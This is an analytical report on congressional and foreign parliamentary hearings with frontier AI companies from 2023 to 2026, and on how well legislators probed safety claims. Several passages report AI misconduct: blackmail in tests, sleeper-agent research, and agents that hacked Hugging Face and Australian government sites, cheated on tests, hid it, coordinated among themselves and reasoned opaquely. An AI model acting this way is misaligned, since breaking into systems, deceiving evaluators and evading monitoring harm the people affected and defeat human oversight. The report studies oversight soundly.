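Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not expect anyone to pause AI development, because the industry was in a gold rush. Leach takes this evidence that senators thought AI was unstoppable as a reason for not regulating, but it can also be read as support for regulation. Blumenthal complained that the gold rush had no rules and too few law enforcers, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced AI models.

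Some of these problems arise because Leach chose representative passages without counting how often each belief appeared, so a reader can't tell whether most senators shared a belief or only those quoted. Leach is also an open critic of the industry and had no second coder to challenge the choice of passages. Other research supports the general concern, though. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives promoted the same narrow idea of privacy, as control over one's own data, at every one of more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020.

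### What senators asked Sam Altman in 2023

The first of the six hearings, on May 16, 2023, is the best known. Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 is far behind current models, but senators' questions about it are easy to place on the five-step scale.

Many of the questions were at step 1, the bottom of the scale. Senator John Kennedy, for example, was requesting opinions when he asked the witnesses to say in plain English which rules they would adopt. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new system, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

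A senator considering a bill has good reason to ask for proposals, and Altman's were fairly concrete, but they did not address whether GPT-4 was safe. He also later changed his position. In May 2025 he returned to the Senate with executives from Microsoft, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and all four urged Congress to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift in posture.

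Coons came closer to the central safety claim when he observed that OpenAI's approach depended on how it decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. But he then asked whether it would work better to train models on a set of written principles. Altman responded to the point about deployment anyway, saying that a model had to meet a safety bar before release and that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 after finishing its training. He described practice, at step 3, but did not say where the bar was, who set it or how GPT-4 scored against it. A follow-up on any of these would have been a probing question.

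The strongest exchange was with Senator Jon Ossoff, who asked which capabilities should trigger the licensing requirement that Altman had proposed. Altman offered to send an answer later, but when Ossoff pressed him for a view on the spot, he named the ability to manipulate what people believe or do and the ability to help create new biological agents. Ossoff was formally still asking for an opinion, but because he persisted, the committee got two thresholds that members could have compared with GPT-4.

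They could also have compared the testimony with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which had been public since March. The card reported that the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and had found it ineffective at doing so. It also disclosed that the center had not tested the final version and had not been able to train the model further for the task. A member who had read those pages could have asked, "What did the version you released score on this test?" That question is at step 4, and asking it takes no technical training, only a few hours for the member or an aide to read the document.

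Another exchange shows the value of a second witness. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus later pointed out to the committee that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Marcus had no inside knowledge of OpenAI, but he noticed that Altman had answered an easier question, which a busy senator can miss.

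### Google before the House in June 2026

By 2026 the subject had become more concrete. On June 4 a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The witnesses were Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum; Jack Cable of the software security company Corridor; and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The chair, Andy Ogles, put all four under oath.

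Joyce's opening statement gave members useful information about attackers. Google had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop a "zero-day" exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. She also warned that attackers could exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Her statement contained much less about the safety of Google's own models. She said that the company designs its products for "inherent safety" and "continuously" enhances its safeguards, but these claims are so vague that being under oath makes little difference. The statement gave no test result or threshold for any model.

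A step-4 question could have changed that. For example, a member might have asked how many attempts to misuse Gemini for hacking had got past its safeguards in the last three months, and how Google counted them. Google might have declined to answer in public, since a detailed reply could help attackers, but it could not easily have called the question too vague.

The easiest figures to check came from Cable, who did not work for a frontier company. He told the subcommittee that Anthropic had used its Mythos model to find and disclose 1,500 software vulnerabilities, and that the software's owners had fixed only 6% of them, or 90, leaving more than 1,400 open. These figures show how slowly defenders can act, but they offer little evidence about whether Mythos itself is safe. Cable also had a commercial interest, since his company works on preventing vulnerabilities and his main advice was to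 shift spending towards prevention. But his figures came from Anthropic's own published data, which members could look up.

Meserole's position is harder to classify because the Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An analysis by type of organization might not count it as business. Meserole told members of Congress that he did not intend to advocate particular policies, then asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls. Counting him and Joyce, half of the panel's witnesses represented the frontier industry in some way.

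Ogles had already endorsed part of what the companies say about themselves before anyone testified. He said that leading laboratories were building guardrails to refuse help with biological weapons, and that the danger came when a foreign adversary copied a model and removed them. Copying is a real problem, but he took for granted that the original guardrails work, and a safety hearing might want to establish whether they do. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026), its summary of the day, had a headline about the need for American leadership in developing and deploying frontier models.

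### Many topics in one afternoon

The breadth of the subject also weakens members' questions. On April 16, 2026, two House Oversight subcommittees held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and people who use AI at large companies. The two chairs wanted to hear how AI could "promote American dominance" and how Congress could relieve the strains on it, according to Rep. Burlison's office (2026).

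Members also raised several other subjects. James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots, according to a SecurityWeek account that Rep. Min's office also posted. In the same account, William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal to use a person's likeness in AI-generated pornography, and John McGuire worried that a model might refuse a lethal military order on moral grounds. Yassamin Ansari brought up the war with Iran, AI's energy use and the climate. Each of these subjects could fill a hearing. When members cover six in an afternoon, a witness needs to answer only one question on each and faces no follow-up.

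Some of the evidence deserved questioning. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told the roundtable that raising productivity growth by one percentage point a year would make the US economy 22% larger by 2045. ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) adds that this would cut annual deficits by $640 billion. The 22% is just compound growth, because $1.01^{20}$ is about 1.22, and it would be the same if the extra productivity came from better roads. It is not evidence on the important question, which is why AI would add one percentage point rather than a tenth of that.

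Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and used to develop video games, is the obvious person to look at to see whether members with technical training do better. He chairs the House science committee's research and technology subcommittee, so he has influence over who testifies. On December 1, 2026, his subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is improving American lives. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists as witnesses a biotechnology executive, the head of an organization for veterans, the founder of a company called Rhodium Scientific, and the mathematician Terence Tao. They were sensible choices for a hearing about benefits, but none of them could have answered for a frontier company's tests, however expert the chair's questions were.

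In June 2025, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and surgeon by training, questioned Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, at a House hearing on competition with China. The chair, John Moolenaar, had opened the hearing by comparing AI to the space race, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Dunn instead asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally for months before doing something harmful. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whose account appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the session the most serious discussion of highly advanced AI that Congress had held.

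Dunn had found the right material. Anthropic's published system card for Claude Opus 4 reported blackmail in 84% of runs of one version of the test, so a member could have gone straight to step 4 and asked for the rate after the company tried to fix the problem. One hearing each is a weak basis for comparing two members. But Dunn's questions depended on someone having read a company's research, and committee staff can do that for any member, whatever the member's degree.

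### When the company does not come

In the autumn of 2026, committees were investigating a frontier company's conduct without the company present. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 written questions in August, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen.

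On September 30, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on the break-in. Its chair, Josh Hawley, had already opened an investigation, as Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley told the hearing Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

The senators still learned a surprising number of step-4 facts from a witness outside OpenAI. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 had joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. He said the agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

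Senator Ruben Gallego then asked Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, in ways they could not fully follow. Gallego's question sounds like a request for a forecast, at step 1, but Hobbhahn answered it with evidence. When asked how anyone could monitor such systems, Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet, which an executive of a company that sells them might have found harder to say.

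At a House Oversight hearing on December 2, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the incidents resulted from human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Representative Maxwell Frost, who said that companies must be responsible for securing the systems they operate. Both points are reasonable, but only someone from the company could have told Frost who chose the settings and whether anyone objected.

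The next scheduled hearing, on December 10, also has no frontier developer on its witness list. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses for the session, which will cover frontier AI and the risk of a major incident. They come from two security companies, an industrial cybersecurity coalition and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry.

### Private channels

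Companies also talk to Congress in private. The most prominent example is the nine AI Insight Forums that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues organized between September and December 2023. At the first, senators met behind closed doors with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as union leaders and civil rights advocates. In May 2024 the organizers published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense. The forums let many senators hear experts at length without cameras or the five-minute limit on questioning, and Park's findings on grandstanding suggest that this might improve the discussion. But without a transcript, the public can't check whether senators asked for evidence or whether anybody corrected a misleading answer.

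More recent briefings have been smaller and focused more on specific models. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security staff a classified briefing on the hacking abilities of their latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that the committee's members had their own session with Anthropic in May about Mythos, which the company had held back from full public release because of the security risk.

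Anthropic sent Logan Graham of its "red team", the staff who attack the company's own models to find dangerous abilities, so members could question someone who knew the tests directly. An attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties instead concentrated on preserving America's lead in computing power, and asked whether federal agencies were using Mythos. The account is secondhand and may leave out better questions, but it suggests that access to the right person is not enough without preparation.

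Lobbying is the most routine channel. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. These sums are small for such companies, and a few salaries could account for much of them. On its disclosure forms, a company has to list the bills and subjects it lobbied on and whether it contacted the House or the Senate, but not which members it met or what it told them. If a lobbyist assures a senator's aide that a model passed its safety tests, a later committee will have no disclosure record of it to compare with what the company says under oath.

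### Should committees still call the companies?

One objection to industry testimony is that the witnesses have a stake in the answer, with the consequences the cheap-talk model predicts. The hearings also show practical problems. Companies can decline to come, as Altman did in September, or send an executive who knows about attackers but not about the company's own evaluations. Their claims can also influence members before the questioning starts, as Ogles's opening statement shows. Evaluators such as METR now know enough about some incidents to explain at least part of what happened without the company's testimony.

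But their knowledge depends on access a company gave them, and some facts only the company has. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers had manipulated Claude into automating much of the work, citing the company's central role in detecting and disrupting the attack. Because the attackers had used Anthropic's own product, its records were the best evidence of what they did with it. The committee's letter also relied on Anthropic's published report for its account of events, so the committee had good reason to question the company about it.

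Companies are also the only source for the reasons behind a release, test results they chose not to publish, and what they plan to build next. Only they can commit themselves to a change. A METR researcher can tell a committee that OpenAI's test environment was too weak, but cannot commit OpenAI to fixing it.

Much of the disagreement goes away if committees treat executives as witnesses to facts rather than as advisers. Kennedy asked Altman which rules Congress should adopt. Such questions give a company influence over a decision that belongs to legislators, and other people can answer them just as well. But few people other than Altman can tell Congress what score GPT-4 got, or who approved the settings for the July evaluation. On that view, Congress questioned him at the wrong time. He appeared in 2023, when senators mostly wanted his opinion, but not in September 2026, when they had specific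 events to ask about.

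## What did the October 2026 hearings in New York, Sydney and London find out?

Frontier AI companies faced public questions in October 2026, though not in Washington. Within nine days, their representatives appeared before the New York City Council, an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney and a House of Commons committee in London. Members could ask about AI agents that had recently broken into outside systems, and about researchers who had left the leading companies and warned publicly about the work there. The hearings differed in whom they called and in what order, which makes them useful to compare, but three are too few to prove that one format is better than another.

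### New York: four companies among 106 speakers

On October 5, all 51 members of the New York City Council sat as one committee, called a Committee of the Whole, for the first time since 2022. The council was also considering ten bills to regulate AI in the city, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. The city called the hearing the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). That claim can only be about city councils, because a US Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on OpenAI's runaway agents five days earlier.

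A city council is an unusual place to question frontier developers, but *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) explains that states and cities are stepping in because Congress has not acted. In late September, President Trump signed an agreement under which the companies take voluntary steps and largely police themselves.

The companies that testified at the New York City Council hearing chose their own witnesses. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, the head of its red team, who had briefed House members in May, while OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). SpaceXAI sent nobody, despite a subpoena. The council also heard three former researchers: Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and had earlier worked at OpenAI; Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI; and Alex Turner, formerly of Google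 DeepMind.

Council members had plenty to read before the hearing. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, an open archive run by the civic technology group BetaNYC, includes 45 documents for it. The briefing paper among them is dated October 2, the Friday before the Monday hearing, which left members one weekend to read it. Jumaane Williams, who monitors city government as its elected Public Advocate, had also published a report on AI in mid-September.

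The hearing lasted 10 hours, 8 minutes and 12 seconds, and BetaNYC counts 830 speaker turns by 106 people, an average of 5.7 minutes per speaker and 44 seconds per turn. Only four of the speakers were company witnesses and three were former researchers. With an average share of the time, these seven would have had about 40 minutes in total. They presumably got more than that, but questioning companies still took up much less than the full ten hours.

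Coxon gave the council the most useful claim of the day, that most of the companies' new code comes from AI and that employees have stopped reviewing it with much care. He had left only weeks before, and the companies keep records of who reviewed which change, so a council member could have asked Graham what share of last month's AI-written code a person had read. Kokotajlo claimed more broadly that the companies are poor at spotting misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and are getting worse at it. This was less useful to the council because "poor" has no obvious measure.

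Turner told the council how Google had decided to sign a contract with the Pentagon. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Turner had already made this accusation in an essay in July, and Coxon had already described his fears on social media when he resigned. Within days of Coxon's posts, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, but nothing he told the council had a comparable effect.

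The hearing could add a reply from the companies. Izaguirre reports that their panel told officials that AI systems were already improving people's lives and that the companies were laser-focused on safety, but neither statement gives the council anything to check.

Williams took a cleverer approach, asking the companies, "What is the one guardrail that you don't want to see happen," and why. He was trying to get them to make a statement against their own interest. The New York City Public Advocate's *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards* (2026) explains that lawmakers should then aim for that guardrail.

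The companies could see the purpose of the question, and a witness who expects the council to adopt whatever rule he objects to will name one he can accept. Even an honest answer would only identify the rule that costs the company most, and an expensive rule may do little for safety. The second half of the question, which asked for a reason, is better because a reason can contain facts. Williams also put the question to four competitors at once, and any differences between their answers would have shown where each felt vulnerable.

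His evidence was weaker when he cited a conversation with Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself. The worry has a serious basis in instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. But a chatbot's comments on the subject are poor evidence of how it would act. Repeated tests, such as the blackmail tests that Representative Neal Dunn raised in Congress in 2025, are better evidence.

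### Would a number have helped?

According to Stan, none of the four companies' witnesses could put a number on the worst-case risk from AI. Among the former researchers, Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", and Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, possibly ending in extinction.

If Graham had said 1%, the figure could not have come from an evaluation. A company can count how often a model does something dangerous in a test, but the chance of a global catastrophe also depends on models that do not exist yet, on what competitors build and on how governments respond. Nearly all of the answer would rest on assumptions about those things. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of rare accidents from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but frontier AI has no such records. A request for the probability is therefore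 a request for an opinion in numerical form, which puts it at step 1 of the five-step scale.

Nobody could mark the answer afterwards either. Say a council member thinks that a forecast of 1% and a forecast of 5% are equally likely to be right, and the period they cover then passes without a catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the 1% forecast was the right one becomes

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.95}\approx 0.51$$

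The member's confidence in the 1% forecast has moved from 50% to 51%. If the alternative were Turner's one in three instead of 5%, it would still rise only to about 60%. A company could therefore name a low figure with little risk of being discredited by later events, so the council would have learned little from hearing one.

A better argument for asking is that a company that keeps building something it thinks might be catastrophic has decided the risk is worth taking, and a number would make that decision visible. New York has about 8.5 million people, so a 1% chance of an event that killed all of them would amount to 85,000 expected deaths, far more than any official would tolerate from a bridge. A company that calls the risk low has already made a rough estimate, so it is fair to ask what "low" means.

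Even so, the council could not conclude much from the silence, because "we don't know" is probably the truth. The companies do have other information they could share, such as how many times since January their agents had entered an outside system without permission, how long staff took to notice each case, and whether any of the systems belonged to New York City. Logs would have supported those answers, and the systems' owners could have compared them with their own logs.

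### Sydney: one breach and its dates

The Australian hearing on October 6 was about this kind of incident. On June 18 an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Medicare site was one of several Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents breached that month. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breaches public less than two weeks before the hearing, so the members of the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence already knew roughly what had happened.

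Sam Altman declined to appear, as he had in Washington. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology, according to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The dates in Pearlman's account make it possible to work out where the time went:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The model accesses the Medicare statistics | 0 |
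| August | OpenAI learns of it | 44 to 74 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a publicly available government address | 84 |
| September 23 or later | Albanese tells the public | At least 97 |
| October 6 | Kwon apologizes in Sydney | 110 |

Most attention went to OpenAI's delay in telling the government, which lasted between 10 and 40 days. The company took longer, between 44 and 74 days, to find out what its own model had done. A duty to report incidents immediately would have made no difference in June or July, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to report.

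Kwon's commitments cover both parts of the delay. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. To catch breaches sooner, it would monitor its models more during training, and it was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. These are step-2 answers, but they are useful because a later committee can measure them. That committee would need to settle whether "immediately" means from the first suspicion or from the end of an investigation.

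The most worrying detail is that OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents, after the news that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Without that more conspicuous break-in, the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered, so it is quite possible that the review will find other breaches.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company had not uncovered any unauthorized access to Australian government websites, and that if it had, it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Pearlman took this as a dig at OpenAI. His testimony shows the value of calling rival companies, because Orr volunteered a standard that a committee can now hold Anthropic to. But what Anthropic uncovered depends on how hard it looked, and OpenAI could truthfully have said in July that it had not uncovered any such access. The natural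 follow-up would be to ask how many months of agent activity Anthropic had searched, and by what method.

OpenAI said that the model accessed no personal health records or sensitive data while it searched for answers to its test. Unusually, the Australian government can check this claim itself, because the model's requests went to Australian computers, which should have kept their own logs. It has set up a task force to investigate. Kwon also described the breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". He may have meant this to be reassuring, but "not super sophisticated" could equally mean that the websites were easy to get into.

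The hearings did not establish why weeks passed between the discovery and the email, or why OpenAI wrote to a public address despite its government contacts. Only OpenAI's internal messages could show who knew what in August and whether anyone argued for an earlier warning.

Towards the end, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, asked Kwon for a 60-second "elevator pitch" to persuade Australian parents and workers of the benefits of AI and of working with the big AI companies. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Hastie may have wanted to see how weak the pitch was, and many voters would ask the same question. In a JWS Research survey in August, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity. But OpenAI had come to Sydney partly to repair its reputation, and the question gave its witness a minute to do so.

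Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere. This is a smaller concession than it might appear, because the company had already promised to report its own breaches and a law would bind its competitors too.

### London: the critics go first

The House of Commons committee had prepared for longer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, published its invitations to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta three weeks before the hearing. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reports that it had also approached Coxon by then. He was not on the final witness list. Members also had *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), an introduction published by the House of Commons Library on October 12, the day before the hearing. It covers possible risks and how governments might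 manage them. This helps with the knowledge gap, but the Library has no more access to the companies' test records than MPs do.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three one-hour panels. The first, at two o'clock, consisted of two former OpenAI researchers, Kokotajlo (in his second hearing in nine days) and Steven Adler, and the researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. The companies appeared at three. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department appeared at four, with the director of the AI Security Institute.

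Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance for risk was "catastrophically high". He also said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that someone at OpenAI had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling the technology dangerous. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) also reports that a former OpenAI researcher told MPs of an Anthropic employee who "considered a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity".

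The claim about blocked research was the best one for MPs to raise with the next panel. Because a witness had said that the unpublished research existed, they could ask OpenAI for a list of it. The 5% figure was much weaker because it was secondhand and had the same defects as the number sought at the New York hearing. Still, Anthropic's representative was about to testify and could have said whether any evidence supported it.

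Byrne's committee did use the order in this way. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) states that members "immediately put" the insiders' evidence to the companies. Members also asked how the firms worked with the AI Security Institute. Byrne then summed up the second panel's evidence as "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He took the officials' evidence as an admission that the government had not decided how or when to act.

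Both findings are about policy, not tests or thresholds. The officials' admission also added little new, because Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, had already written to Byrne on September 23 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the same letter he confirmed that he had not written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation "last week", which leaves open whether he had done so at another time.

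Disagreement among the companies is more interesting, because if four firms differ on which rules they could accept, none can claim that its own view settles what is technically possible. A committee that hears all four together can discover such differences in an hour, more easily than in private meetings with each.

Hearing the critics before the companies helped, but probably less than it could have. The first panel gave members fresh questions, but it also gave the companies an hour's notice of the criticisms. The critics had finished by the time the companies answered, so none of them could challenge an evasive answer on the spot, as Gary Marcus had done with Sam Altman in the Senate in 2023. A committee could keep the fresh questions and still let critics respond by calling the insiders first and bringing one of them back for ten minutes at the end, or by sending the companies' answers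 to the first panel for written comment.

The choice of company witnesses also limited what MPs could learn. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff who heads its policy work for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, who has the same role at that company. Rob Sherman is Meta's vice president for global policy, and Owen Larter is a senior director at Google DeepMind. People in such jobs can say whether their company would accept a rule, but unless a colleague has briefed them, they are unlikely to know how many runs produced a virology score or which snapshot of a model the testers used. Even a briefed witness can rarely answer a second follow-up question.

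The committee was partly responsible for this. Its notice, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), gave examples of questions it might ask: whether the law should require safety testing before release, whether the firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and what stops competition from driving safety standards down. It makes sense for a company to send someone from its policy team to answer those questions. If the committee had announced that it would ask about a named model's biological tests, it would have had a stronger case for insisting that the person who ran them appear.

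Technical witnesses cannot give a committee everything it needs. Graham runs tests for a living, but the New York panel still could not give a figure for the worst-case risk, because no witness of any background could have given a well-founded one. A head of testing also cannot normally promise that the company will change its policy. A committee with an hour for four companies might do better to hear only two, with one witness from each to answer factual questions and another to make commitments.

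Some of the questions from the three cities are easy to place on the five-step scale. In most of these, the questioners could have asked for evidence with little extra effort. The last column gives this reference's own suggestions.

| Question | Step | A version that asks for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New York: how likely is the worst case? | 1 | "What result would make you stop training a model, and how close did your latest one come?" |
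| New York: which guardrail do you least want, and why? | 1 | "Which of our ten bills would have applied to something you did this year, and to what?" |
| Sydney: what is your 60-second pitch for AI? | 1 | "What did the model read on the Medicare site, and how do you know it read nothing else?" |
| London: do you accept mandatory incident reporting? | 2 | "How many incidents in the past year would the rule have covered, and how many did you report?" |
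| London: what prevents a race to the bottom on safety? | 3 at best | "When did you last delay a release because of a safety result, and what was the result?" |

The hearings contained hundreds of questions, and these five are not a fair sample. The committee published the two London entries in advance, and members may well have sharpened them on the day. But nothing in the right-hand column requires a technical degree.

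### Former employees as witnesses

Two of the three hearings relied on former company employees. These witnesses are best placed to get around the access gap without the company's cooperation, but what they can offer depends a good deal on when they left.

| Witness | Left | Claim that would be easiest to check |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully |
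| Turner | Google DeepMind, by July 2026 | Google signed a Pentagon deal while policy staff were still reviewing proposed terms |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | The company blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts |
| Adler | OpenAI, late 2024 | Staff met resistance to describing the technology as dangerous |

All four claims are about how people in the companies behave rather than what a model can do. Former employees have an advantage here because outside testers can measure a model but seldom find out that someone shelved a forecast. A former employee's claims are most valuable when they lead to documents, since a committee that knows a forecast existed can ask for it specifically.

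Former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Adler acknowledged to MPs that OpenAI's culture may have changed since he left. Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI's internal pressures is firsthand, but he had been gone for two years when the Hugging Face attack happened, which he told the New York hearing the company took days to discover. On that subject he is a well-informed outsider, much like the evaluators who testified in Washington.

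There are also reasons to discount what they say, as with any witness. People who resign over safety are more worried than those who stay, so a panel of them will sound more alarmed than the average employee. Some now work in related fields. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which might benefit if standards became compulsory. Kokotajlo also spoke in both New York and London, so adding up the warnings from the two hearings counts him twice.

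The strongest objection to relying on former employees as witnesses is that there are so few. Most employees with doubts about a test still work for the company and have signed confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo and Turner are public critics who would presumably have testified voluntarily, but they testified in New York under subpoena, probably because a subpoena gives a witness some protection if a former employer complains of a breach of confidence. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, also invited current and former employees to come forward confidentially. Confidential sources can tell a committee which questions to ask without having to appear.

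### From the London session to ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on November 18, five weeks after the hearing. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. The illustrations below are not the committee's own.

| Gap | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| 1. No definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Companies set their own thresholds |
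| 2. No legal power to get access to models | Public testers need the company's consent |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Nobody outside the company has to confirm that a model stayed below a threshold |
| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | The model that entered Medicare's site was still unreleased |
| 5. No required safety evidence before release | A company can launch first and publish its case later |
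| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | OpenAI chose when to tell Australia |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator that disliked a result could only object |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | People whom an AI system harms may struggle to get compensation |
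| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | An employee who reports a shelved forecast may lose her job |

The section on independent verification is only about a page long, but whether verification could work depends on the neighboring gaps. To check a claim that a model stayed below its maker's danger threshold, an outside verifier would need the company's evidence (gap 5), probably the model itself (gap 2), and a threshold that the company had not chosen for its own convenience (gap 1). If Britain closed gap 3 alone, a verifier might only confirm that the company had followed its own rules.

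After an independent test, somebody has to act on the result, and the committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. While OpenAI was still assessing GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, a public tester could easily have reached a different conclusion. No British authority would have had the power to delay the launch while the two sides argued (gap 7).

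The committee also concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament and drawing on research, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. Verifiers would establish the facts for elected politicians to use in setting that limit, which should reassure critics of relying on experts.

The insiders' hour seems to have shaped the report more than the companies' did. To support a central premise, that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, the committee cites its own questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23. The inquiry began with the panel of former insiders and researchers, so they almost certainly answered these early questions. They may be right, and the summer's break-ins support them. But a committee asking for independent verification might have reported the companies' replies, or cited some measurement of the gap, before treating the premise as settled.

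It was also generous to claims about benefits. The committee takes an OECD estimate that AI could raise British labor productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and converts it into "up to" £38 billion of extra output annually and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those figures use the top of the range. The bottom would give about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after a decade on the same arithmetic.

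To close the gaps, the committee proposes five approaches that it thinks may all be necessary: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. These proposals are broad for such a short inquiry. The committee calls the report the first in a series and plans to keep the inquiry open to return to questions the witnesses left unanswered.

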